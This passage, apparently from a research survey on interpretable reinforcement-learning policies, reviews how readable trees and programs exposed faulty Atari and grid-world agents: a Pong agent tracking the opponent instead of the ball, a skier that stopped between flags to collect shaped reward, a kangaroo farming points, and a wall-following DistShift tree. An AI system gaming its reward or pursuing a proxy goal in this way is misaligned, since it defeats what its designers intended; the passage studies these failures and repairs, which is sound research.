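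The simplest repair is to remove the opponent from the list of objects and retrain. SCoBots with this change averaged 17.5 points on the original game, so removing the opponent did not lower their score. Delfosse and colleagues explain that an agent can win by hitting the ball at steep angles, which the opponent struggles to reach from any position. The repaired agents also play well when the opponent is hidden, but their success on the original game is more informative, because hiding an object that is not among their inputs cannot affect them.

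The tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled for Pong in 2018 had the same protection from the start, because its inputs included nothing about the opponent. The expert network it imitated played from the screen image, so it could have learned the shortcut. Even if it had, the tree would have had to express the expert's moves in terms of the ball. Leaving out an input can therefore prevent a shortcut in the tree while hiding one in the expert.

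A different repair changes the reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. (Their printed formula uses the distance itself as the reward, but the text makes clear that a smaller distance should earn more.) They introduced this reward mainly because points are rare early in training. To hit a shot that the opponent is likely to miss, the agent has to meet the ball with one of the outer edges of its paddle, each three pixels wide. They estimate the chance of a winning shot as

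(6 / 156) · 0.78 ≈ 3%,

where 156 is the range of the paddle's positions in pixels and 0.78 is the chance that the opponent misses such a shot. A random agent needed about 2,230 steps on average before it saw a reward. With the extra reward, a beginning agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

Delfosse and colleagues add that agents trained this way do not rely on the opponent, but they give no scores for this. Too much of the extra reward might also teach an agent to return every ball but rarely win a point, because the reward is highest when the middle of the paddle is level with the ball, while winning shots come from the paddle's edges.

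Kohler and colleagues repaired a policy without retraining it. Their method, INTERPRETER, produces the editable programs discussed in earlier sections. It first drops inputs that never change, such as the paddles' horizontal positions in Pong. Next, it imitates a trained network over ten rounds of 10,000 steps each. It then writes the best decision tree as a Python program and merges redundant branches.

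One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position. They replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test and changed nothing else. The edited program did as well as before on the original game and no longer lost performance on LazyEnemy.

The edit is also the best evidence for the diagnosis, at least for this program, because it changes a single variable in the policy and the failure disappears. Hiding or freezing the opponent is weaker evidence because it changes the game, and an agent may react to that in several ways. Such a simple edit works because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly equal, so the threshold that suited one also suits the other. If a shortcut used a quantity on a different scale, someone would have to find a new threshold or train again.

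Kohler and colleagues edited programs for two other games. The line they added in Seaquest, described earlier, corrected a problem with the reward, while the change in Tennis improved a policy that simply played poorly. Good play in Tennis depends on which side of the net the player is on, so they distilled a 32-node program for each side and added a test that chooses between them. The combined program outperformed single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

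The masked images are a fourth repair, one that needs no readable policy. Blüml and colleagues use their masking study to dispute the claim that an agent needs a symbolic list of objects to avoid the Pong shortcut. The table supports them, since removing the background improved the score on LazyEnemy by at least 12 points in every variant, and the agents were still neural networks. However, the idea of testing Pong with a different opponent came from the tree, and without that test nobody would have known that the masks helped.

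### Altered versions of other games

HackAtari contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and agents struggle with variations of many games besides Pong. Blüml and colleagues had 128 people and several kinds of agent play the original and one variation of each of 15 games. People improved on 13 of the 15 variations. The IMPALA agent, which lost the least performance among the deep agents, still lost more than half of it on ten.

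In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a highway. One variation stops all the cars, which makes crossing trivial, and people's scores rose from about 18 to 36. The DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 and the PPO agent's from 31 to about 8, while the IMPALA agent's rose from 33 to 35. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in the air and destroy a wall of blocks. Coloring the ball and paddle red cut the PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. An agent that saw only white boxes scored 259 before the change and 256 after, because its input contains no color.

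These tests are good at revealing that something is wrong, but they often don't show what it is. The Freeway result shows that the DQN and PPO agents depend on the cars' movement. They may time their steps by a particular car, or they may never have learned to walk around a stopped car in their path. Deciding between these explanations requires further tests or a policy that people can read. In Pong, the researchers had a specific explanation before they altered the game, so the result was much easier to interpret.

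The study also includes SCoBots with decision trees. Their performance fell by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games, and they had the smallest overall drop of any agents tested. This does not show that trees generalize better than networks, since the two also received different inputs. A list of positions protects an agent from color changes, whatever kind of policy the agent uses. On most variations that change how the game works, all the agents that received objects instead of full images, including the trees, still lost much of their performance.

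### Finding the objects

All of this depends on a correct list of objects. In their main experiments, Delfosse and colleagues took object positions from the console's memory rather than the screen, using a tool called OCAtari that they describe as nearly perfect. But *OCAtari* (2023) reports mixed results for Pong. The tool never missed a ball, but only 60% to 76% of the balls it listed counted as correct. For the opponent's paddle, the figure was 85% to 93%.

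Delfosse and colleagues suggest that SCoBots prefer the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers, which makes it less reliable. The console does not draw the ball in every frame, but its position may stay in memory. If the object list contains the ball even when the screen does not, flicker cannot explain the preference. The shortcut may then have arisen because the paddle's height was as useful as the ball's.

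To test a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues omitted objects from the list 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels on each axis. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose their actions with neural networks, so the experiment does not show that a tree would do as well. A tree's hard thresholds could make it more sensitive to small errors.

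Grandien and colleagues built the first SCoBots that learn to find objects on the screen without labeled examples. Their extractor learns to reconstruct each image from separate objects and a background, using motion between frames to help locate the objects. It then groups similar objects into types and tracks them across frames. Finally, they used a method called ECLAIRE to turn the trained network into if-then rules that vote on the action.

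| Best average score for the rules | Objects from memory | Objects found by the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Boxing | 91.2 | 51.8 |

The Pong result is encouraging, although it is an average of only five games and comes from the best of four configurations. With more relations and the same network size, the rules scored −7.6. In Skiing, the extractor often misidentified trees as the player, and Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent for that game.

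Even in Pong, the extractor often missed the ball. This error is worrying because it gives an agent an incentive to watch the opponent instead. Such a shortcut would also be hard to detect by reading these policies. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their rule sets are difficult to interpret, since they contain many rules with long conditions, and several rules that recommend different actions can apply at once. Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by following a single path through a tree, which isn't possible with a set of voting rules.

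## Kangaroo and Skiing: rewards that ask for the wrong behavior

The Pong agents had a sensible reward but pursued it by an unreliable method. Delfosse and colleagues also describe two games in which the reward itself is the problem. In Kangaroo, agents earn points from a side activity and neglect the goal stated in the game's manual. In Skiing, the reward for the main task arrives so late that agents fail to learn from it, and the first attempt to correct this taught an agent to stand still.

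### Kangaroo: punching monkeys instead of saving the joey

According to Kangaroo's manual, a mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and tries to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. In *HackAtari*, an early paper on the collection of altered Atari games, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) found that fighting monkeys scores 4.5 times higher than pursuing the goal in the manual.

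The SCoBots paper illustrates the habit with one path through a decision tree, which explains a single action. Such a path might show that the agent punches because a monkey is close. But a kangaroo on her way to the joey also has to punch monkeys that block her, so one path can't show that the agent never climbs. Someone would have to read much more of the tree, or watch a game, to find that out.

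To change the behavior, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress along the route to the joey. Let Δx be the number of pixels the kangaroo moves to the right in one step, and Δy the number she moves up. The added reward is

- Δx + Δy/5 on the lowest floor and the second floor above it, and
- −Δx + Δy/5 on the other two floors.

Moving 10 pixels to the right on the lowest floor earns 10 points, and climbing 10 pixels earns 2. The paper describes this reward as based on the distance to the joey, but the printed code doesn't use the joey's position. Its programmer knew the route and hard-coded the direction to walk on each floor.

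The agents trained with this reward, which the paper calls guided agents, completed the level in 100% of the tests. The deep agents and the unguided trees did not complete it. The reward may not fully explain this result, because a person also removed inputs and actions they considered unimportant from the guided agents. In Kangaroo, the guided agents kept 8 of the 18 possible actions and lost every action that combines a punch with a movement.

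### What the score hides

The paper reports scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%:

normalized score = 100 · (agent − random) / (human − random).

In Kangaroo, random play scores 52 and the human scores 3,035, so the unguided tree's score of 2,776.6 normalizes to 100 · (2,776.6 − 52) / (3,035 − 52) = 91.3%.

| Agent | Score | Normalized | Completes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
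| Deep agent | 790 | 24.7% | no |
| Unguided tree | 2,777 | 91.3% | no |
| Guided tree | 4,050 | 134.0% | yes |

Judged only by its 91.3%, the unguided tree would seem to play almost as well as a person. Its score also varies by about 1,330 points either way, so a score around 4,000 could come from an agent that rescues the joey or from one that ignores it. In an older version of the environment, a deep agent reached 13,297 points, or 444%, but we can't tell from that score whether it ever got to the top floor.

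The table also casts doubt on the diagnosis. If punching monkeys earned more points than saving the joey, the guided tree should have lost points by climbing, yet it scored higher than the unguided one. The HackAtari experiments suggest that agents instead have trouble finding the way up. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, a small group of people improved from 2,344 points to 12,200, and those points must have come from the rest of the game. A PPO agent trained on the normal game fell from 1,838 points to 0 without the monkeys, possibly because it had learned only to punch. But a PPO agent trained on this version from the beginning also scored 0, even though it had no monkeys to distract it. Agents did learn to reach the joey when they had no enemies and started on a random floor, sometimes close to the top.

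So the unguided agents may have punched monkeys partly because they could find no other way to score. The reward is still partly at fault, because it gives points early for behavior that doesn't lead to further progress. How much it is at fault depends on what the designers wanted, and the sources differ on this. *OCAtari* describes the goal of the game as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the baby.

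### Skiing: an agent that stopped between the flags

In Skiing, the agent loses 3 to 7 points at each step as a time penalty. At the end of the run, it receives a large reward proportional to the number of flag pairs it skied through. These rewards match the sport, but they make it hard to work out which of many earlier moves earned the final reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its value. The agent also receives the final reward as one sum for all the flags.

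The unguided tree and the deep agent both averaged −23,004, which is worse than random play at −17,098. A human scores −4,336. The two agents' spreads are also identical, so both kinds of agent had probably settled into the same few fixed behaviors.

Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags:

R₁ = D(Player, Flag1).x + D(Player, Flag2).x.

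As with the Pong reward, the formula as printed seems to favor larger distances, but the aim was to draw the skier between the flags. The agent went between the flags and stopped. R₁ depends only on the skier's position, so a skier who stays in the right place collects the best possible value at every step. Moving on brings up the next pair of flags, which may be off to one side.

They then added a second term, R₂ = V(Player).y, which rewards downhill speed and gives no reward to a skier who stands still. With both terms, the guided tree averaged −6,530 (±3,326). The paper describes this as reaching human scores, though it is about 83% on the normalized scale.

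One printed path from a Skiing tree picks "right" because the left flag is more than 15 pixels to the skier's right. Delfosse and colleagues present this as the correct action for the right reasons, and it is a sensible way to steer. But an agent that planned to stop between the flags would need the same test to get there. To detect the stopping, a reader would have to check which action the tree picks once the skier is between the flags.

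### What the readable concepts contributed

Anyone who knows the manual and watches a game can see that the kangaroo stays on the bottom floor or that the skier has stopped, so nobody needed an interpretable policy to find either fault. The same was true of the divers in Seaquest.

The list of named objects helped because a person can use quantities such as the player's position and the distance to a flag to write a new reward in a few lines. With only pixels, they would first have to find the skier in the image. The decision tree did not help, because the added reward acts while a neural network is being trained, and VIPER extracts the tree afterward. The HackAtari paper, whose agents all play from the screen image, reports reproducing the results with the same added rewards but gives no scores for them.

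A more recent system from the same laboratory separates the two contributions more clearly. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) train one neural network per skill, such as moving up or handling threats. A language model writes a reward for each skill from the game's manual and the list of objects. A higher-level policy, either a short set of readable rules or a neural network, then picks the skill to use at each step. In Kangaroo, this system's versions progressed farther than ordinary agents, which still spent most of their effort on threats. The version with a neural higher-level policy also progressed farther, so the gain seems to come mainly from the separate rewards. The readable rules mattered more when the researchers removed all threats from Seaquest. There, the versions with rules improved, while the fully neural one was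 less robust.

Emunds and colleagues also report progress toward the manual's goal separately from the score, which is the most direct way to show what can't be seen from the Kangaroo scores. They warn that a person has to check the rewards the language model writes and adjust thresholds and priorities.

### When an added reward changes the best policy

Reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning, has led to many failures like that of the skier who stopped. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

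*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces this to a row of positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose someone adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without a time limit or discounting, the agent earns the most by going back and forth forever and never reaching the goal. Subtracting an extra 3 points for each step back removes this incentive, because a round trip then loses 2 points.

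Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a step from s to s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of T steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses the requirement that the final state have potential zero, since a nonzero potential there could change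 which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with different Q-values. The potential therefore works like a first guess about which states are good, which experience can later correct. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes the potential stays fixed during training.

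The theorem has opposite consequences for the two games. Skiing's own reward favors the right behavior, so adding a potential could speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. Suppose a place between the flags has a potential of 100. The agent earns 99 points once for getting there from a state with potential zero, then loses 1 point for each step it stays. A reward of 100 for every step spent there would instead encourage the agent to stay. The main text of the SCoBots paper gives the flag reward as the change in distance from one step to the next, which is close to the safe form. The appendix, which reports that the agent stopped, gives the reward as the distance itself.

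In Kangaroo, potential-based shaping would help only if the agents had failed to find a better policy than punching monkeys. If punching monkeys truly earns the most points, it remains the best policy after shaping, so a repair has to change which policy is best. The reward that Delfosse and colleagues added is only partly potential-based. Walking back along a floor subtracts the reward for walking forward, so pacing gains nothing. But when the kangaroo loses a life and returns to the start, the code gives zero reward instead of subtracting what she earned for her progress, and she can earn the same reward again in her next life. Because the rewards no longer cancel, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

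Rewards that a network learns from people can fail in the same way as the first Skiing reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was already high when the agent was close to success, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Some of these failures can be detected without reading the policy or the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write added rewards for small grid worlds and ran short training trials. Their program raises a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time. They call this test a rule of thumb and report false alarms. It works only when success is defined separately from reward, as it is for Kangaroo by the level-completion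 test.

### Inspecting the reward function

Another approach is to examine the reward function before training a policy on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that this may be easier than examining the policy, because goals are often simpler than the means of reaching them. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the driver's turns but knows the car will end up at the airport.

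One study examined neural networks trained to predict rewards. In one grid world, an agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block, which is in one of two corners. A saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the state after each move, although the true reward also depends on the state before it, which shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block is visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this on images made by hand. The output was close to 1 when the goal was removed altogether, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one, leaving the other visible.

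Russell and Santos had earlier fitted decision trees to reward functions and read the trees. Michaud and colleagues object that the original function may have failures that a simplified model does not capture. They did not test this against a fitted tree, but their grid world shows how it could happen. In ordinary play, "the agent is on the goal" and "no goal is visible" are true at the same moments. A tree fitted to ordinary play could use the first rule, match the network perfectly and look correct. The same objection applies to distilled policies.

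Finding a fault in a reward function is not enough to predict how an agent trained on it will behave. When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners, the learned reward gave badly wrong values, yet a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Adding a potential-based shaping term can change every reward value without changing the best policy, while swapping the values of the two best states can change behavior completely. The Skiing reward needed no interpretation, since it was one line long and used only named quantities, but its effect still became clear only after an agent had trained on it.

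## DistShift: a wrong goal read from a tree trained directly

The Pong shortcut was found in a tree distilled from a network. One objection is that a distilled tree is a second policy, which can have faults that the network lacks or hide faults that the network has. Marton and colleagues avoid this problem by training the tree directly. Kohler and colleagues cite one of these trees as their other example of detecting misalignment. It showed that an agent had learned to follow a wall instead of looking for its goal.

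### Measuring information loss

Marton and colleagues measure information loss, the drop in performance when a trained policy is converted into a readable one, with Cohen's d. It compares the average reward before and after the conversion:

d = (average reward of the trained policy − average reward of the applied policy) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of rewards. By convention, a d above 0.8 is a large effect.

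They tested two kinds of converted tree. One kind imitates a neural network. The other starts as a soft tree, whose tests each combine several inputs, and is then discretized so that each test compares a single input with a hard threshold. Their own method, SYMPOL, needs no conversion.

| Task | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Discretized soft tree | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
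| Cart-pole | 0.63 | 1.21 | 4.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Acrobot | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Lunar lander | 4.78 | 8.16 | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | −2.01 | −1.17 | 0.75 | −1.04 | −0.04 |
| Pendulum | 13.12 | 4.10 | 7.57 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| Average | 3.449 | 2.527 | 3.126 | −0.019 | 0.306 |

SYMPOL's information loss is zero by design because the tree it trains is the tree it applies. The values in its column, like those for the neural network, reflect only differences between validation and test games. Its average is close to zero because the negative value for Mountain Car cancels the positive ones. The average absolute value is about 0.40 for SYMPOL and 0.32 for the network.

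The averages for the converted trees are also hard to interpret, because d depends on how much the scores vary. On the lander, the depth-5 tree lost 453 points and the depth-8 tree lost 406, but the deeper tree has the larger d because its scores varied less. On Mountain Car, a gain of two points gave a d of −2.01. The clearest losses are on the lander and Pendulum, where the network scored −169 in validation and the distilled trees scored −1,251 and −854.

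How much performance distillation loses also depends on how it is done. Marton and colleagues fitted their distilled trees to 25 recorded games of the network, or about 12,500 states with their actions. Their VIPER trees scored between −200 and −169 on the lander. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) reports a score of 164 on the lander and a perfect 500 on cart-pole for VIPER with a maximum depth of 6. Ringer and Tokic's larger distilled trees mostly matched their networks, and on the lander the tree did better than the network, possibly because the network had overfitted.

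### How SYMPOL trains a hard tree

SYMPOL adjusts a tree in many small steps, the way one trains a neural network. To do this, it writes the tree as a sum over its leaves:

π(s) = Σ a_l · L_l(s).

Here a_l holds the action probabilities in leaf l, and L_l(s) is 1 if state s ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. A tree with one test has two leaves, so

π(s) = a₁ · S(s) + a₂ · (1 − S(s)),

where S(s) is 1 if the state passes the test and 0 if it fails. In a deeper tree, L_l(s) is a product with one such factor for each test on the path to the leaf.

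Since S jumps at the threshold and has no slope to follow, SYMPOL calculates it in two steps. For input s_i and threshold τ, it first computes the smooth function

σ(s_i − τ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and then rounds the result to 0 or 1. With a pole angle of 0.1 and a threshold of 0, σ is about 0.525, which rounds to 1. The agent acts on the rounded value. When the algorithm calculates how to improve the tree, however, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ, which is about −0.25 with respect to the threshold. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient. The gradient is only approximate, but the policy that plays the game is a hard tree at every moment of training.

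The choice of input works in a similar way. Each test stores a weight and a separate threshold for every input. The input with the largest weight gets a 1 and all others get a 0 (one-hot encoding), so the test uses a single input. The straight-through gradient again leaves out this hard choice. For cart-pole, a tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and stores 508 weights and 508 thresholds, but the finished tree uses only 127 of the thresholds. Marton (2026) acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that the gradient can show that the current input is a poor choice, but not which input would be better, so training has to find a good one largely by trial and error.

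The direction of each change comes from PPO, the method behind several of the Pong agents. It uses the advantage of an action,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which is positive if the action turned out better than the policy's average in that state. PPO then makes the action more likely, but it stops rewarding the change once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction, to prevent abrupt jumps. A second model, the critic, estimates V. Marton and colleagues use an ordinary neural network for this because nobody has to read it, and the agent no longer needs it after training.

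The tree depends heavily on that network during training. When Marton and colleagues gave the critic the same architecture as the policy, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.08, on a scale where 1 is the best version and 0 is close to the worst.

Trees are also unstable to train. If the test at the top changes, many states move to branches whose tests suited other states. SYMPOL therefore makes frequent updates from little data at first, and by the end collects 128 times as much data before each update. The batches from which it calculates gradients grow at the same rate. The score fell to 0.37 with a fixed batch size and to 0.60 with a fixed amount of data per update. Training on the simpler control tasks is still fast, averaging 29 seconds per million steps, compared with 24 seconds for a neural network.

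### A tree that follows the wall

DistShift is a small grid world in the MiniGrid collection. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Marton and colleagues limited the agent's view to a three-by-three block of cells. The goal is always in the top right corner, and the lava never moves.

SYMPOL solved the task consistently, but when Marton and colleagues inspected the tree, they found that it had not learned the task as described. The tree keeps an empty cell on the agent's left, which on this map amounts to following the wall, and it avoids stepping into lava but has not learned how to get around it. This strategy doesn't involve looking for the goal, and the agent reaches it because the wall leads there.

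This showed faintly in the scores, where SYMPOL averaged 0.939 and the neural network 0.951. If Marton and colleagues kept MiniGrid's default reward, which is 1 − 0.9 · (steps taken / 252) on this map, the tree needed about 17 steps and the network about 14. The three extra steps are consistent with an agent that follows the wall, but few people would investigate a difference of 0.012.

Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava to random places. In one layout, the agent followed the wall until it got stuck at the lava. In another, it walked past the goal when the goal was in the cell on its left, and got stuck at the lava again. The second layout is better evidence of a wrong goal. Getting stuck could also mean that the agent lacks the skill to go around an obstacle, but in the second layout it only had to turn left and take one step to reach the goal.

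They retrained the tree on random layouts, and it now solved them. The new tree has seven tests and eight leaves. Written as a list in which the first matching line decides, it is:

```
goal to the left                           -> turn left
goal to the right                          -> turn right
wall two cells ahead:
    goal diagonally ahead to the right:
        lava to the right                  -> turn left
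        anything else to the right         -> go forward
    goal directly ahead                    -> go forward
    neither                                -> turn left
no wall two cells ahead:
    lava directly ahead                    -> turn right
    anything else                          -> go forward
```

Four of the seven tests now look for the goal, so the change in training had the intended effect.

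The list also shows two weaknesses that Marton and colleagues do not discuss. The policy moves forward into lava when the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, the cell to the right is empty, and there is a wall two cells ahead. The rules it follows in that case don't check the cell directly in front. Marton and colleagues describe the retrained agent as having learned to avoid lava, which may be true of the layouts they tried but is not true of this one.

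The policy's other weakness appears in larger rooms, because the agent reacts to the goal only when the goal is in a neighboring cell. Otherwise, with no lava in the way, it walks straight ahead until a wall is two cells away, then turns left. This route can bring it close to every cell in a small room, but in a large empty room it would tend to circle near the walls and miss a goal in the middle.

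Each weakness is a specific prediction that someone could test by building one room. A reader can find the weaknesses in a few minutes from the list, whereas test games in random layouts would reveal the first one only if the right arrangement of lava, goal and wall happened to come up.

### What reading added to a simple test

The case for reading the tree is weaker for the original fault. DistShift was designed to expose agents that don't generalize, and anyone who knows that the goal never moves can think of moving it, as the CoinRun researchers did with the coin. Marton and colleagues report that policies that can't be read got stuck the same way the tree did, so the test alone was enough to show the problem.

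Marton and colleagues reply that such a fault could go unnoticed in a black box, because someone first has to design a test that exposes it. This was an obstacle in Pong but hardly one in DistShift. The researchers who read the tree had also chosen the environment, so they knew what kind of fault to expect. The case doesn't show that someone without this knowledge would have spotted it. It is also a single example, for which Marton and colleagues show the agent's behavior in two random layouts but give no success rate over many.

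A test can show that an agent gets stuck when the goal moves, but this could happen because it memorized a sequence of moves, heads for the top right corner or follows the wall. Reading the tree showed which of these explained the failure.

Information loss matters less in this case than Marton and colleagues suggest. They argue that a distilled tree could not be trusted here because distillation often changes the policy. But their distilled trees scored 0.952 and 0.954 on DistShift, slightly above the network, so there was no loss as measured by reward.

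A better argument for direct training is that a distilled tree can earn the same reward as its network while following a different rule. When the goal never moves, the tree could act on the goal's position while the network follows a fixed route, and Cohen's d would not detect the difference. This can't happen with SYMPOL, because the tree is the agent. For the same reason, its tree can't be used to explain a neural network trained on the same task. Only the test with moved objects showed that other policies had the fault too.

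### The price of a small tree

Anyone who wants this guarantee has to accept the tree's performance. On the lunar lander, SYMPOL averaged −57 and the neural network averaged 241. On Pendulum, SYMPOL scored −323 and the network −191. SYMPOL matched or nearly matched the network on cart-pole, Acrobot and continuous Mountain Car, and scored higher (0.953 against 0.760) on a grid world with a gap in a wall of lava.

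Marton and colleagues explain this pattern by the form of the tree's tests. Each test is axis-aligned, meaning it checks a single input. This suits a grid world, where a cell either contains lava or doesn't, but it works poorly for landing a spacecraft, which depends on combinations of position, speed and angle.

SYMPOL's trees are fairly small. A tree of depth 7 can have up to 255 nodes, but many of its tests are redundant. For example, a state that has passed the test x ≤ 0.5 will also pass x ≤ 0.6. After Marton and colleagues removed such tests, the trees for the five control tasks had 50.5 nodes on average, compared with 60.3 for distilled trees of depth 5 and 291.6 for those of depth 8.

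This is still much larger than the 15 nodes of the retrained DistShift tree. The trees for cart-pole averaged 39 nodes, although far smaller ones can balance the pole. One example had 59 nodes, and many of its lower nodes tested the cart's position, which the agent doesn't need in order to solve the task. Nobody has shown that a person could find a wrong goal in a tree of that size.

A small tree can do better on the lander than SYMPOL's did. Ringer and Tokic's pruned 63-node tree, made by distillation, averaged 206 points. Distillation, which Marton and colleagues criticize, therefore produced the better small policy here, though the scores are not directly comparable because Ringer and Tokic's version of the lander had continuous engine power.

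Marton's thesis repeats the earlier paper's reinforcement learning results without adding new ones, but is more explicit about the method's limits. Training can be unstable, trees deeper than ten levels are difficult because their size grows exponentially with depth, and tasks with many inputs need a lot of memory. Marton suggests traffic light control as an application, since queue lengths and waiting times suit simple thresholds.

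### Other ways to train trees and programs directly

In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) offer an explanation of why it is so hard to learn a tree from reward alone. They study a 2021 method in which the agent can either make a move in the game or ask a question about the state, such as whether x ≤ 1. Each answer narrows down where the agent might be, and each move erases the answers. If the agent bases its decisions only on the answers since its last move, its questions and moves form a decision tree. A reward or penalty for each question controls the tree's size.

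In a room with four cells and the goal in the bottom right, an optimal tree needs only one question, which is whether the agent is in the left column. If it is, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes down. But before the agent asks this question, all four cells look the same to it. The value of a move is then an average over cells where the move is good and cells where it is bad, and the mix changes with the policy. Reinforcement learning consistently failed to find the known optimal trees for very simple tasks, but it succeeded on tasks where the agent could observe everything relevant.

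SYMPOL instead fixes the tree's maximum depth in advance and adjusts all the tests together. Kohler and colleagues consider the fixed depth a drawback, since a tree that is too large needs pruning afterward and one that is too small can't represent a good policy.

Hu and colleagues train short programs instead of trees. Each program is a series of if-else statements whose conditions are weighted sums of the inputs. An earlier method trains a mixture of many such programs and then extracts the most likely one, which can ruin the policy. On a task where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, the mixture scored 363 and the extracted program scored −506. Further training raised the extracted program's score only to −224.

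Their own method, DiPRL, pushes the mixture toward a single program during training by penalizing its entropy H, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the programs. The share of probability that extraction throws away is at most

1 − e^(−H).

An entropy of 0.25 allows a share of up to 22%, and 0.01 allows at most 1%. The guarantee covers the choice of program but not the change from soft conditions to hard ones, which can also lower the score. In the maze, DiPRL's final program scored 220, well above the repaired program but below the mixture.

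DiPRL's results on the control tasks suggest that much of SYMPOL's trouble with the lander comes from axis-aligned tests rather than from direct training. Its programs averaged 260 there, close to the 283 of a neural network. For cart-pole, it found a program with one condition that earns the full 500 points:

push left if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, otherwise push right,

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. A single slanted boundary does the work of dozens of axis-aligned tests, though a reader has to make sense of a weighted sum. Hu and colleagues have not tested whether people understand these programs better than other policies. They also warn that readable code may lead people to trust a policy whose behavior nobody has validated, a risk that the missing lava check in the retrained DistShift tree illustrates.

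*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses no gradients. Like OMDT, it treats the search for a tree as a mixed-integer program. It separates the environment's rules from the constraints that define a tree, so a computer can search many parts of the problem in parallel. The paper reports that the method is about ten times as fast as earlier ones and handles environments with far more states.

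Other researchers let a language model write the policy. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), the model writes Python programs for games with several players. It receives the three best earlier programs with explanations of how they play, and a separate module helps it fix code that fails to run. The model revises each program until it wins more than 60% of its games against a pool of stored opponents, and the program then joins the pool. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes such systems as replacing the hand-designed rules that older methods used to propose new programs. These systems also lose no information, because people read the same program that plays the games.

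## The HyperCombinator: what linear coefficients say about a policy

The third use claimed for interpretable policies is seeing which inputs drive an agent's actions. A linear policy seems to show this directly, because it has one coefficient for each input. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) build an agent that switches between a few linear formulas. They state that their method does not provide feature importance, although Kohler and colleagues cite the paper as an example of feature importance analysis.

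### Reading a linear policy

For a robot that has to choose how hard to drive a joint, a linear policy computes

a = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + b,

where s₁ to sₙ are the inputs and a is the action. If s₁ rises by one unit and nothing else changes, the action changes by w₁, whatever state the robot is in. A neural network has no such number, because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others.

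Linear policies can do surprisingly well. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained them on six simulated robots. Their linear policy for the humanoid scored 6,440, against 6,482 for a neural network, and the one for the cheetah scored 4,149 against 4,800. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) reported a linear humanoid policy that averaged over 11,500, the highest score published at the time.

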